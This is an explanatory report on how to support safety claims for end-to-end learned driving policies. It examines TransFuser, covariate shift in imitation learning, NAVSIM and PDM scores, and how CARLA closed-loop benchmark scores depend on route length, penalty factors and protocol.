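# Safety assurance of end-to-end learned driving policies

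## End-to-end driving policies and what a safety claim must state

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network that turns data from cameras, radar or LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a path for the next few seconds or directly into steering and braking commands. Engineers train the network on the driving task as a whole. In the older, modular design, one program detects the objects around the car, another predicts where they will go, and a planner picks a path between them. Each program passes on its result in a form that a person can inspect, such as a box around a cyclist with a predicted track.

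*End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, traces end-to-end driving back to 1988, when a small network called ALVINN steered using a camera and a laser range finder. The survey defines an end-to-end system as a fully differentiable program that takes in raw sensor data and produces a plan or control commands. Because the program is differentiable, a training algorithm can use errors in the final plan to adjust all the layers together. The layers pass each other long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning. An end-to-end system need not be entirely opaque, though, because the network may also produce readable outputs, such as a map of nearby vehicles.

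Proponents of end-to-end driving argue that engineers tune the parts of a modular system for different goals, such as precision for an object detector and safety and comfort for a planner, so a better detector may not improve the driving. They add that errors accumulate across modules and that hand-written planning rules handle the variety of real roads poorly. Chen and colleagues expect joint training to optimize every component for driving, save computation through shared layers, and possibly keep improving with more training resources alone. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) also lists having fewer components as an advantage, and lack of interpretability as the main drawback.

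### One control step

*TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) describes a driving policy for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. At each step, the policy joins the images from three cameras into one strip that covers 132 degrees. It sorts the LiDAR points into a 32-by-32-metre grid seen from above, with 12.5-centimetre cells. An extra layer of the grid marks the target point, a position on the route that serves as the navigation signal. Separate networks process the image and the grid. At several depths, a transformer (a network that weighs every element of its input against every other) mixes information between them, so the policy can relate a distant traffic light in the image to a crossing car in the grid. The result is a list of 512 numbers, from which a small recurrent network computes four waypoints, the future positions of the car.

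The rest is ordinary control engineering. Two PID controllers, which are feedback formulas that convert the gap between a desired and an actual value into a command, take the waypoints as input. The direction from one waypoint to the next sets the steering, and the distance between them sets the speed, so widely spaced waypoints lead to throttle and closely spaced ones to braking. After the car moves, the sensors deliver a new frame and the cycle repeats.

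Even an end-to-end policy drives with some hand-written code around it. In TransFuser, this code includes a rule that makes the car creep forward for 1.5 seconds after it has stood still for 55 seconds, unless the LiDAR detects something directly ahead. Chitta and colleagues added the rule because a network trained on cars waiting in traffic tends to stay stopped. An assessor has to examine the network and this code together.

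Later versions of TransFuser changed the output and the inputs. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) replaced timed waypoints with a path and a separate target speed. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) introduced TransFuser v6, which adds radar and takes three target points instead of one. This version scores about 95 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes.

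### Learning from an expert, and drifting away from it

All these policies learn by imitation. A program records the sensor data and the path taken while an expert drives. Training then adjusts the network to bring its waypoints as close as possible to the expert's. Researchers call this basic form of imitation learning behaviour cloning. TransFuser's expert was a rule-based program with access to the simulator's true state. It drove at 4 metres per second, slowed to 3 inside junctions, and stopped whenever it forecast a collision with surrounding traffic. Chitta and colleagues recorded 228,000 frames of its driving at two per second, or about 32 hours. On their own test routes, which had dense traffic and staged hazards, the expert still collided with another vehicle about once every 3.6 kilometres.

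Even a flawless expert's recordings contain only situations that the expert's own driving led to. Suppose the learned policy drifts 30 centimetres towards the kerb. The expert never drove there, so the network has no example of steering back, its next output is worse, and the car drifts further. This mismatch between the inputs in training and those the policy meets in use is called covariate shift. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) dates the first observation of it to Pomerleau's work of 1989, and *DART* (2017) reports that his self-driving car steered towards the edge of the road and could not recover.

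Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the worst case as a bound:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Here $J(\pi^*)$ is the expected cost of a drive of $T$ steps by the expert, $J(\pi)$ is the same for the learned policy, each step costs at most 1, and $\epsilon$ is the probability that the policy errs in a situation drawn from the expert's driving. At each of the $T$ steps, the policy has a chance $\epsilon$ of making its first error. After that, it may be in unfamiliar situations and err on every remaining step, of which there are up to $T$. With an error probability of 1 in 10,000, the bound allows one extra mistake in a drive of 100 steps and 100 extra mistakes in a drive of 1,000. If one error did not lead to others, the figures would be 0.01 and 0.1.

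In their remedy, DAgger, the learned policy drives and the expert supplies the right action for every situation that comes up. These answers are added to the training data, the policy is retrained, and the process repeats over many rounds. The extra cost then grows roughly as $uT\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ now measured on the policy's own driving. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the drive if the expert takes over immediately. It is small for a wobble within the lane but large for pulling out in front of a lorry, and more rounds of training do not reduce it.

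The quadratic bound is a worst case, and real policies have learned shortcuts that help them recover from drift. *Hidden Biases* found that leading CARLA policies steer strongly towards the nearest target point. This pulls a drifting car back to its route but also makes it cut corners. TransFuser v6 depends less on the target point. But Nguyen and colleagues trained it by behaviour cloning alone, and they attribute most of the remaining gap between it and the expert to compounding errors and the inability to recover once off the route.

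Covariate shift also makes the choice of test important. An open-loop test feeds the policy recorded driving and compares its plan with what the recorded driver did. The plan never changes the next frame, so the test measures only $\epsilon$. Errors can compound only in a closed-loop test, where the policy drives in a simulator or on a road and its actions affect what it encounters next.

### Operating conditions and supervision

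Every driving system is designed for a limited set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, called its operational design domain. The CARLA policies in *Hidden Biases*, for example, all drove below 35 kilometres per hour, so their results do not apply to motorways.

Situations within a domain differ widely in exposure, which is how often they occur per kilometre or hour of real driving. A crash rate depends on exposure as much as on skill. If a policy crashes in one of every ten encounters with a hazard, and the hazard occurs once in 100,000 kilometres, it causes one crash per million kilometres. If the hazard occurs once in 1,000 kilometres, the same policy with the same test result has one crash per 10,000 kilometres. Benchmarks usually distort exposure on purpose, because ordinary driving is mostly uneventful. For example, one real-world test set that Nguyen and colleagues used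 concentrates on events that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving.

A safety claim must also state whether a human supervises the system. In driver assistance, a human watches and must step in when the system errs, while in automated driving nobody has that role. A crash rate from supervised driving reflects the human and the system together, so an assessor cannot apply it to the system alone.

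Most announced systems labelled end-to-end still rely on human supervision. On 3 September 2026, the British developer Wayve and the ride-hailing company Uber opened a service in London that takes passengers anywhere in the city except to airports (Wayve, 2026). Drivers remain on board, as Lewis reported in *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London* (2026). A pilot in Tokyo, announced in Business Wire's *Wayve, Uber and Nissan Announce Collaboration on Robotaxis*, is due in late 2026 with a trained safety operator in each car. The announcement uses the phrase "end-to-end AI autonomous driving system" for Wayve's technology, but this is the companies' own label, and a press release is not enough to establish how much hand-written code surrounds the network. Nissan also plans to build Wayve's software into the next generation of its driver-assistance system, ProPILOT, with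 a first model in Japan in 2027, according to Dnews' *Η Nissan και η Wayve ενώνουν δυνάμεις για την ανάπτυξη του ProPILOT*. The prototype paired that software with Nissan's own LiDAR-based perception. Lambert (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*, reported a production agreement with a two-year horizon.

Some cars also drive without human supervision. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, and that Tesla's Robotaxi fleet was at one million in early September. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) reports that Tesla's total was nearly two million miles by the end of that month, driven in parts of six metropolitan areas, mostly on low-speed routes, with few highways.

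### The parts of a safety claim

An invented example of a testable claim is that version 4.2 of this policy, driving unsupervised in daylight on London streets with limits up to 30 miles per hour, has fewer than one injury collision per two million kilometres, with 95% confidence. It specifies a kind of harm, a rate per distance, an operational design domain, a software version and a confidence level. Omitting any of these makes the claim hard to refute. Without the kind of harm, the developer can decide after each event whether it counted. Without the domain, kilometres driven in easy conditions can hide a high collision rate in difficult ones. The version matters because the next update may drive differently, and the confidence level matters because a short record without crashes is compatible with a wide range of true crash rates.

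According to Teslarati, Tesla said its unsupervised operation up to July 2026 had recorded "zero notable incidents". Tesla had disclosed 380,000 unsupervised miles by then. Zero events over that distance may be a good sign, but evidence could not yet disprove the claim as worded, because "notable" is not a kind of harm that an outsider could count, and the claim specifies no software version or confidence level.

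"Scores 95 on Bench2Drive" is even further from a safety claim. The score combines collisions, traffic violations and unfinished routes into one number, so it doesn't measure any specific harm. It also isn't a rate per distance, and the benchmark provides little distance for calculating one, since its 220 routes of about 150 metres total about 33 kilometres. The routes are in simulated towns that nobody proposes as an operational design domain. The score doesn't describe a single version of the software either, because Nguyen and colleagues averaged it over three separately trained networks. The "± 0.3" beside their best result reflects variation among those three networks, not a confidence level for any event on a road.

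### Why end-to-end designs make such claims harder to support

An assessor can test a modular system one component at a time. For example, a specification may require the detector to find a pedestrian at a given distance, and the assessor can check this on a test bench without the rest of the car. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls this modular assurance and notes attempts to extend it to learned components by defining the interfaces through data, but predicts that the present method will reach its limits in fully autonomous driving. An end-to-end network has no specified interface where such testing could begin. Many of these networks also predict depth or nearby vehicles, but Chen and colleagues observe that in most of them these predictions have no explicit effect on the driving decision.

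A policy's behaviour also comes from its training data, and a code review cannot reveal that part of it. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with TransFuser v5. They kept the network and the amount of data the same but rewrote the expert that produced the training data to ignore things the policy's sensors could not register, such as a pedestrian behind the car. The policy's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2, which has routes of about two kilometres, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive, which has short routes.

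Retraining can unintentionally change a policy's behaviour. When the same researchers redesigned the handling of target points for v6, infractions fell overall, but cars left their route more often because the network no longer steered them sharply back towards the target. An engineer who repairs one module can argue that the others still work as before, but retraining may have changed every weight in the network, so earlier test results are no longer sufficient evidence that the new version is safe.

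*Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) points out that safety standards fit end-to-end driving policies awkwardly. One of them, ISO 21448, covers hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned, such as a network misjudging a foggy road. The paper uses formal verification, which computes a guarantee for a whole mathematically described set of inputs, including ones no car has ever met, and applies it to steering in poor visibility. For complete driving policies, such proofs are far less developed than benchmarks. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that benchmark performance still dominates the public evidence, so an assessor building a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in its domain) will mostly start from benchmark scores.

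## Testing on recorded driving

Open-loop tests are the cheapest way to test a policy. The images are real, nobody is at risk, and a computer can work through thousands of recorded scenes in parallel. For years the usual grade for a plan was displacement error, the average distance between the positions that the policy predicts and those that the recorded driver reached:

$$\text{displacement error} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert$$

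Here $\hat{p}_t$ is the predicted position at future moment $t$, $p_t$ is the recorded one, and $T$ is the number of moments compared.

The formula includes the driver's path but not what lay beside it. If the driver waited behind a parked van and the policy plans to pass it with plenty of room, the error is several metres even though nobody is in danger. A plan that shifts the driver's path half a metre towards a cyclist has a much smaller error but may end in a collision.

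### Planning without looking

In 2024, Li, Yu and colleagues showed in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* how little information a planner needed to score well on nuScenes, then the common set of recorded drives for this kind of test. They trained a small network, Ego-MLP, with no camera images, only the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle (its "ego status") and a driving command such as "turn left". They compared it with versions of two camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD, that also received the ego status. They then blanked VAD's camera images and, in a separate test, halved the speed it was given.

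| Planner | Displacement error | Plans that hit an obstacle | Plans that cross a road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD, half the true speed | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |

When VAD was given blank images, its object detection score fell from 45.5 to zero, but its displacement error grew by only nine centimetres. Giving it a false speed moved its plans by about three metres. Much of the reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where carrying on as before is usually right.

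Li and colleagues added the table's last column, the rate of road-edge crossings, which separates Ego-MLP from UniAD where the older measures do not. They also found that an optional step in UniAD, which shifts plans away from other road users, cut collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%. The new measure is also flawed, because a plan can score well by barely moving the car. When they changed VAD's input to indicate that the car was standing still, it planned to stay almost where it was, and its crossings dropped to 1.23%.

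These results show that a policy can have a low displacement error while ignoring its cameras. They concern an older dataset and older planners, so they are not evidence that a current policy does so.

### NAVSIM and the PDM score

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that uses real sensor data but scores a plan by its consequences. The policy receives the data from one recorded moment and plans a path for the next four seconds. A controller and a simple model of car motion then simulate the car following that path on an overhead map, at ten steps per second. All other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the tested car does. The policy receives no new sensor data during the simulation, so this is still an open-loop test.

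The grade is the PDM score, named after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that used the same formula to choose among its own plans:

$$\text{PDM score} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define the terms as follows:

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 without such a collision, 0.5 after one with a static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 otherwise. The car is at fault if it hits something stationary, if it hits anything with its front, or if its side is hit while it is in a junction or straddling lanes.
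- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the lanes, junctions and parking areas, and 1 otherwise.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if at any step the car, continuing at the same speed and heading, would hit something within 0.9 seconds. Otherwise it is 1.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, jerk and similar quantities all stay within fixed limits, and 0 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a fraction of what the rule-based planner could safely cover. It runs from 0 to 1.

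A policy that breaks no rule, drives comfortably and reaches a progress of 0.8 in a scene scores 1 × 1 × (5 + 2 + 4)/12 = 0.917. If it makes the same progress but is at fault in a collision with another car, NC is 0 and so is the score. If a near miss reduces only the time-to-collision term to 0, the score is 0.5.

The published figure is an average over scenes, so higher progress can offset collisions. A policy that hits a car in one scene per hundred and reaches a progress of 0.9 in the rest scores 0.949, while a policy that never hits anything and reaches 0.8 scores 0.917. The first policy would have to crash in more than four scenes per hundred to score lower than the second. An assessor should therefore ask for NC separately.

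To keep easy scenes from dominating, the benchmark leaves out scenes where holding speed and direction scores above 0.8. It also leaves out scenes where the human driver scores below 0.8, mostly because of labelling errors. On the roughly 12,000 remaining test scenes, called navtest, holding speed and direction scores 20.6 out of 100, a network given only the ego status 65.6, TransFuser 84.0 and the human driver 94.8. Cameras and LiDAR make a clear difference here, which they did not on nuScenes. TransFuser's NC averaged 97.7, which means it had at-fault collisions in at least 2.3% of these four-second scenes, or about 280 of them.

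The score leaves out some kinds of failure. A car that brakes for no reason and gets hit from behind is usually not at fault under these rules. Dauner and colleagues also excluded red-light violations, because errors in the traffic-light labels often made the human drivers appear to run red lights.

*NAVSIM* also compares the PDM score with closed-loop results for 151 planners in another simulator, nuPlan, and finds that it matches them much better than a displacement-based score does. nuPlan gave those planners the true positions of everything around them, so the comparison supports the score as a measure of planning but provides little evidence about policies that fail because they misread an image.

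### Restarting the policy off the recorded path

Recorded images cover only the path the human drove, so the original NAVSIM benchmark cannot test whether a policy recovers after drifting off that path (the covariate shift problem). *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) addressed this in NAVSIM v2 by restarting the policy from perturbed states.

Before any policy is tested, software reconstructs each scene in three dimensions and renders new camera images around the place that the human reached after four seconds. The viewpoints lie up to two metres to either side, at half-metre intervals, and every five metres ahead and behind. The policy first plans from the real images. It then plans afresh from each rendered viewpoint, about 12 per scene on average. The restarts closest to the endpoint of its first plan count most:

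$$w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the position of restart $i$, $\hat{x}$ is the endpoint of the first plan, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.1 by default. If distances are in metres, a restart half a metre from that endpoint gets a weight of 0.29 and one a full metre away gets 0.007, before the weights are scaled to add up to one. In practice the nearest one or two restarts determine the result. The final score is the first plan's score multiplied by the weighted average of the restarts' scores.

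Version 2 also extends the PDM score. Driving against traffic and running a red light become multiplying factors, like NC and DAC. The weighted average now includes lane keeping and has two comfort terms instead of one. Other vehicles now brake and follow according to a simple rule, but pedestrians still repeat their recorded movements. The score does not penalize any violation that the human driver also committed in the same scene. This removes false alarms, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it may also hide real failures, since human driving is not always safe.

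Cao and colleagues tested the method on 83 planners in nuPlan. Its scores had a correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop scores when restarts were used and 0.83 without them, a modest gain. Displacement error had almost no correlation with closed-loop scores. The planners again received true object positions, and Cao and colleagues do not claim any correlation with real-world driving. They also checked whether poor rendering caused bad plans. An older camera-only TransFuser scored 62.3 on real images, 61.0 on rendered images from the same viewpoints, and 44.2 on rendered images from shifted viewpoints, so most of the loss came from the shift in position.

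LTFv6, a model related to TransFuser v6 and from the same work by Nguyen and colleagues, scored 31.9 on this test's public leaderboard in March 2026. The leaderboard uses a harder set of scenes called navhard. The best camera-based entry scored 54.5, and a rule-based planner with access to the true scene scored 56.6. LTFv6's NC was 96.5 on the real images and 79.8 after the restarts. Multiplying the scores from two stages lowers every total, so 31.9 cannot be compared directly with 95 on Bench2Drive. The result still raises a concern about recovery that the Bench2Drive score does not reveal.

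A developer who quotes a "NAVSIM v2" score should say which scenes it comes from. Cao and colleagues discourage reporting the extended score on navtest alone, because that leaves out the restarts. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) uses both navtest and navhard, and adds a closed-loop simulator.

### Does a good score predict good driving?

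*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for designs that had been through both open-loop and closed-loop tests. It used rank correlation to compare the open-loop results with the driving score, Bench2Drive's combined score. Rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the designs in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

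| Open-loop measure | Designs | Rank correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement error | 7 | −0.36 |
| PDM score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress (EP) alone | 8 | 0.83 |
| Drivable area (DAC) alone | 8 | 0.71 |
| Time to collision (TTC) alone | 8 | 0.59 |
| Collision term (NC) alone | 8 | 0.45 |

A perfect displacement measure would reach −1, because lower error is better. The table contains too little data to support two conclusions that readers might draw from it: that the PDM score is a good substitute for closed-loop testing, and that avoiding collisions matters less than making progress.

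With eight designs, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.98 for the PDM score's correlation. The interval for the collision term is −0.37 to 0.88, so the term could be nearly as good a predictor as the full score, or useless. The eight designs all score between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision term, so it can't do much to rank them, however important collisions are. Leaving out SafeDrive raises the term's correlation from 0.45 to about 0.67.

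The driving scores are noisy too. Wang and colleagues took them from other papers, mostly from single runs, and estimated that scores vary by about five points between runs of the same model. Several designs adjacent in the ranking differ by less than that. The designs also differ in their sensors, training data and network size. A design normally needs separate training for real images and for CARLA's simulated ones, so its two results come from two trained networks, while an assessor has to judge one. Wang and colleagues left out TransFuser v6 because its configurations for the two benchmarks differed.

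The seven pairs of displacement errors and driving scores printed in the study give a correlation of −0.14, not −0.36. Neither value is distinguishable from zero with so few designs, but this doesn't prove there is no relationship. The 83 planners tested by Cao and colleagues are better evidence. So is a result in the table that supplied the seven pairs, from *Hydra-NeXt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Two variants of a policy called TCP have the same displacement error, 1.70 metres, but driving scores of 23.63 and 36.78. That table follows the CARLA v2 protocol, which lowers the driving score for driving too slowly. The eight PDM pairs follow the Bench2Drive protocol, which reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. The −0.36 and 0.90 correlations therefore come from different designs tested under different rules.

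The difference in protocol also undermines the study's main explanation for SafeDrive's driving-score ranking. Of the eight designs, SafeDrive has the best NAVSIM scores for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, and the third-best PDM score, but only the fifth-best driving score on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which they say triggers "too slow" penalties and timeouts in closed-loop driving. But they also report that the protocol behind these scores excludes slow-driving penalties from the driving score. SafeDrive was also not unusually slow on NAVSIM. Its progress score of 84.3 was higher than Hydra-NeXt's 81.8 and VADv2's 82.3, yet both designs beat SafeDrive on Bench2Drive, by seven and nine points. Something else, possibly including luck, must account for much of the gap.

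### Which decisions open-loop tests can support

Recorded driving is most clearly useful for screening policies before closed-loop tests. If a policy plans to drive into a recorded car within four seconds, an engineer should find out why before running those tests. The cause may be a labelling error, or the other car might have braked in reality, so the engineer has to look at the scene before rejecting the policy. The ego-status network's score of 65.6 on navtest is also a useful minimum, because a policy that scores no higher has not been shown to benefit from its cameras.

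Recorded driving also suits regression checks, which compare a new software version with the last one on the same scenes. NAVSIM gives a deterministic policy the same score each time, so any change in score comes from the policy. Small changes in the average mean little, though. Three training runs of TransFuser that differed only in random seed scored 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4. A list of the scenes that the old version passed and the new one fails is more informative. Developers can run such checks on their own recordings. The analysis tool described in Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics*, for example, calculates the extended terms separately and withholds the combined score if any required term is missing.

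Open-loop results aren't enough to choose between two policies with similar scores or to justify a release. *BLUE* (2026), which uses NAVSIM alongside three CARLA benchmarks, notes that NAVSIM does not model long-term interaction or compounding errors. Even the restarts in NAVSIM version 2 extend a scene to only eight seconds. These tests also can't provide a crash rate, because navtest contains only about 13 hours of driving, in four-second pieces chosen for difficulty and not for how often such situations occur. A policy with no at-fault collisions in any of them could still crash far too often on the road.

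## Running a closed-loop benchmark and reading its score

Researchers mostly run closed-loop tests in CARLA, and a headline figure such as 95 is an average over many simulated drives.

### One route from start to finish

The evaluation software places the car at the start of a route and gives the policy a series of target points. These can be 200 metres apart (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024, *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*), so the policy has to find its own way along the road between them. When the car reaches a set place, the software triggers a staged event called a scenario, such as a parked car's door opening into the lane or crossing traffic running a red light.

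The simulation advances in steps of 0.05 seconds. At each step, the policy and its controllers turn new sensor frames into a command, and the simulator moves every road user. The simulator waits for the policy before advancing, so slow computation does not lower the score. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured a median delay of 521 milliseconds for SimLingo, a policy built on a vision-language model. A real car at 50 kilometres per hour would travel about seven metres in that time.

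Settings outside the network also affect the result. TransFuser v6 moves on to its next target point once the car is within a certain distance of the current one. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues set this distance to 3 metres in training but 5 metres in closed-loop tests, because 5 metres gave the best performance (*Supplementary Material for LEAD*).

During the drive, the software logs collisions and traffic violations. The run ends when the car reaches its destination, or earlier if the car strays more than 30 metres from the route, stays blocked for more than 180 simulated seconds or runs out of time. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe a run in which TransFuser++ (also called TransFuser v5) waited at a traffic light, turned left on green and hit an oncoming car. TransFuser++ then returned to its lane and completed the route. If the collision was its only infraction, the route scored 60 out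 of 100.

### The driving score

That 60 is the route completion, 100%, multiplied by the penalty factor for hitting a vehicle, 0.60. The benchmark's driving score is the average over all $n$ routes:

$$\text{driving score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{RC}_i \prod_{j} p_j^{k_{ij}}$$

Here $\text{RC}_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completed, $p_j$ is the penalty factor for infractions of type $j$, and $k_{ij}$ is how many of them occurred on that route. The product of the factors is the infraction score. Driving off the road has no factor of its own but reduces route completion.

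The success rate is the share of routes completed without a counted infraction. The table below gives the main penalty factors under Leaderboard 2.0 rules, which Bench2Drive also uses. Each row describes a hypothetical policy that finishes every route and commits only one kind of infraction, at most once per route, just often enough to lower its score to 95.

| Infraction | Penalty factor | Routes affected | Driving score | Success rate |
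|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 10% | 95 | 90% |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 12.5% | 95 | 87.5% |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 14.3% | 95 | 85.7% |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 16.7% | 95 | 83.3% |
| Ignoring a stop sign | 0.80 | 25% | 95 | 75% |

The policy in the first row drives 90% of routes perfectly and hits one pedestrian on each of the others, so its driving score is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95. On Bench2Drive's 220 routes, it would hit 22 pedestrians in about 33 kilometres, or one every 1.5 kilometres. A policy that has no collisions but gets stuck halfway along 10% of routes has the same driving score and success rate.

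The success rate doesn't rank these policies by harm either, since the policy that hits pedestrians has the highest rate in the table and the one that ignores stop signs has the lowest. The benchmark's designers chose the penalty factors, and running two red lights lowers the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian, because 0.70 × 0.70 is 0.49.

Leaderboard 2.0 multiplies the score by as little as 0.70 when a car fails to maintain a minimum speed. Bench2Drive leaves this penalty out of both figures and instead has a separate measure, "efficiency", which compares the car's speed with that of surrounding traffic. A car that crawls through a scenario without touching anything can therefore score 100 on Bench2Drive but 70 under the Leaderboard 2.0 rules. Slow driving also makes it easier to react to other road users, so efficiency should be read alongside the driving score. TransFuser v6's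 efficiency is 210, compared with 259 for SimLingo. Bench2Drive's comfort measure is less useful because it mostly reflects how long the car stands still, as Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck*.

### TransFuser v6 on Bench2Drive

Nguyen and colleagues tested several versions of TransFuser v6, and papers cite two of them as the TransFuser v6 result. The best version has a driving score of 95.2 and a success rate of 86.8%. A version with a smaller image network has a driving score of 94.70 and a success rate of 82.10%. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) lists the smaller version's figures in its comparison table.

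The average score of the unsuccessful routes can be calculated from the overall score of 94.70 and the success rate of 82.10%. Successful routes score 100 each, so they contribute 82.10 points to the overall score. The other 17.9% of routes contribute the remaining 12.6 points, so they average 12.6 / 0.179, or about 70. A completed route with one red-light violation scores 70, but a mixture of routes with pedestrian collisions and routes that ended just short of the destination could have the same average. The infraction log is needed to determine what went wrong.

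About 39 of the 220 routes were unsuccessful, or one for every 840 metres of simulated driving. This is not a crash rate for real roads, because every route contains a staged hazard and some of the failures may not involve a collision. The best version failed on only about 29 routes, but it lost more points per failure, averaging 64 points on those routes.

The same calculation can also reveal figures that need explaining. The rule-based expert that trained TransFuser v6 has a driving score of 96.8 and a success rate of 96.6%, so its unsuccessful routes would have averaged about 6 points. A single collision can't lower a route's score that far, so either those routes ended almost immediately or the two figures come from different runs.

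Bench2Drive also sorts its routes by driving skill. TransFuser v6 succeeded on 97.8% of the overtaking routes, 91.7% of those that require emergency braking, 89.5% of those with traffic signs and 72.5% of those with merging, but on only 40% of the routes where it had to give way. Version 5 also scored 40% on giving way, but it scored lower than version 6 on every other skill. Emergency vehicles approaching from behind may partly explain the low score. Zimmerlin and colleagues found that version 5 failed to yield to them because it had no rear camera and could not distinguish an ambulance from other traffic by LiDAR alone. The best version of TransFuser v6 has a 140-degree camera view, which does not cover the rear either.

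### Route length and familiar towns

The CARLA benchmarks differ most in the length of their routes and in whether the policy may train in the test town.

| Benchmark | Routes | Average length | Test town | Training in that town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | 220 | 150 m | All twelve CARLA towns | Yes |
| Longest6 v2 | 36 | 2 km | Six towns | Yes |
| Town13 validation | 20 | 12.4 km | Town13 | No |
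| Leaderboard 2.0 and 2.1 | Secret | Not public | Town14 | Public training and validation routes are in Town12 and Town13 |

Leaderboard 1.0, the first official version, had six types of scenario and no penalty for slow driving, so most policies drove very slowly. Version 2.0 added 38 harder types, which require driving at high speed, leaving the lane or handling unexpected obstacles. Version 2.1, which replaced it in March 2025, kept the same routes and scenarios but changed the infraction score because participants had learned to score higher by stopping early. The new formula raises scores overall, and CARLA advises against comparing them with those from version 2.0.

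Bench2Drive has 44 types of scenario, with one scenario per route. A Town13 route has 90 to 100 scenarios, or roughly one every 130 metres, which is about as dense as in Bench2Drive. But penalties multiply over the 12 kilometres of a Town13 route, while in Bench2Drive the score starts again at 100 on every route.

Zimmerlin and colleagues cut the Town13 routes into short ones with a single scenario each, which effectively measured the effect of route length. TransFuser++ scored 85 on 400 of these short routes, while a larger version scored 1.08 on the full-length routes. Neither version had trained in Town13. The rule-based expert PDM-Lite, which has access to the simulator's true state, scored 99 on the short routes and 40 on the full-length ones. The short routes had no slow-driving penalty, which accounts for some of the drop.

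The arithmetic is simple if infractions occur at random. Suppose a policy finishes every route of length $L$ and commits one type of infraction, with penalty factor $p$, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre. Its expected score is

$$100\,e^{-(1-p)\lambda L}$$

At the same rate of one vehicle collision per kilometre, the policy scores 94 on 150-metre routes, 45 on two-kilometre routes and 0.7 on 12.4-kilometre routes.

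The best TransFuser v6 shows a similar pattern, with 95.2 on Bench2Drive, 62 on Longest6 v2 and 3.5 on Town13. An unfamiliar town adds to the difficulty. When Nguyen and colleagues included Town13 in the training data, a version of the score adjusted for route length rose from 4.0 to 14.7. Bench2Drive can't measure this weakness, because policies may train in every town it uses for testing. A developer needs a test more like Town13 to claim that a policy can handle a new city.

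### A history that is not one series

Placed in order of date, the best-known CARLA scores appear to show a collapse followed by a rapid recovery.

| Date | System | Benchmark | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | InterFuser | Leaderboard 1.0 | 76.18 |
| 2024 | CarLLaVA | Leaderboard 2.0 | 6.9 |
| December 2024 | TransFuser++ | Bench2Drive | 84.21 |
| December 2025 | TransFuser v6 | Bench2Drive | 95.2 |
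| November 2026 | ROSE-Drive with AutoMoT | Bench2Drive v0.0.3 | 97.71 |
| November 2026 | ROSE-Drive with AutoMoT | Bench2Drive v0.0.4 | 97.66 |

InterFuser, a policy that combines cameras and LiDAR, drove in an easier set of scenarios than CarLLaVA did two years later. CarLLaVA's 6.9 was the best entry that Zimmerlin and colleagues listed for Leaderboard 2.0, and it completed only 18% of the route distance on average. Their own TransFuser++ scored 5.6 on Leaderboard 2.0 and 84.21 on Bench2Drive. Those scores are almost 80 points apart for nearly the same policy in the same year, so the jump from 6.9 to 84.21 in the table is very little evidence of progress in driving.

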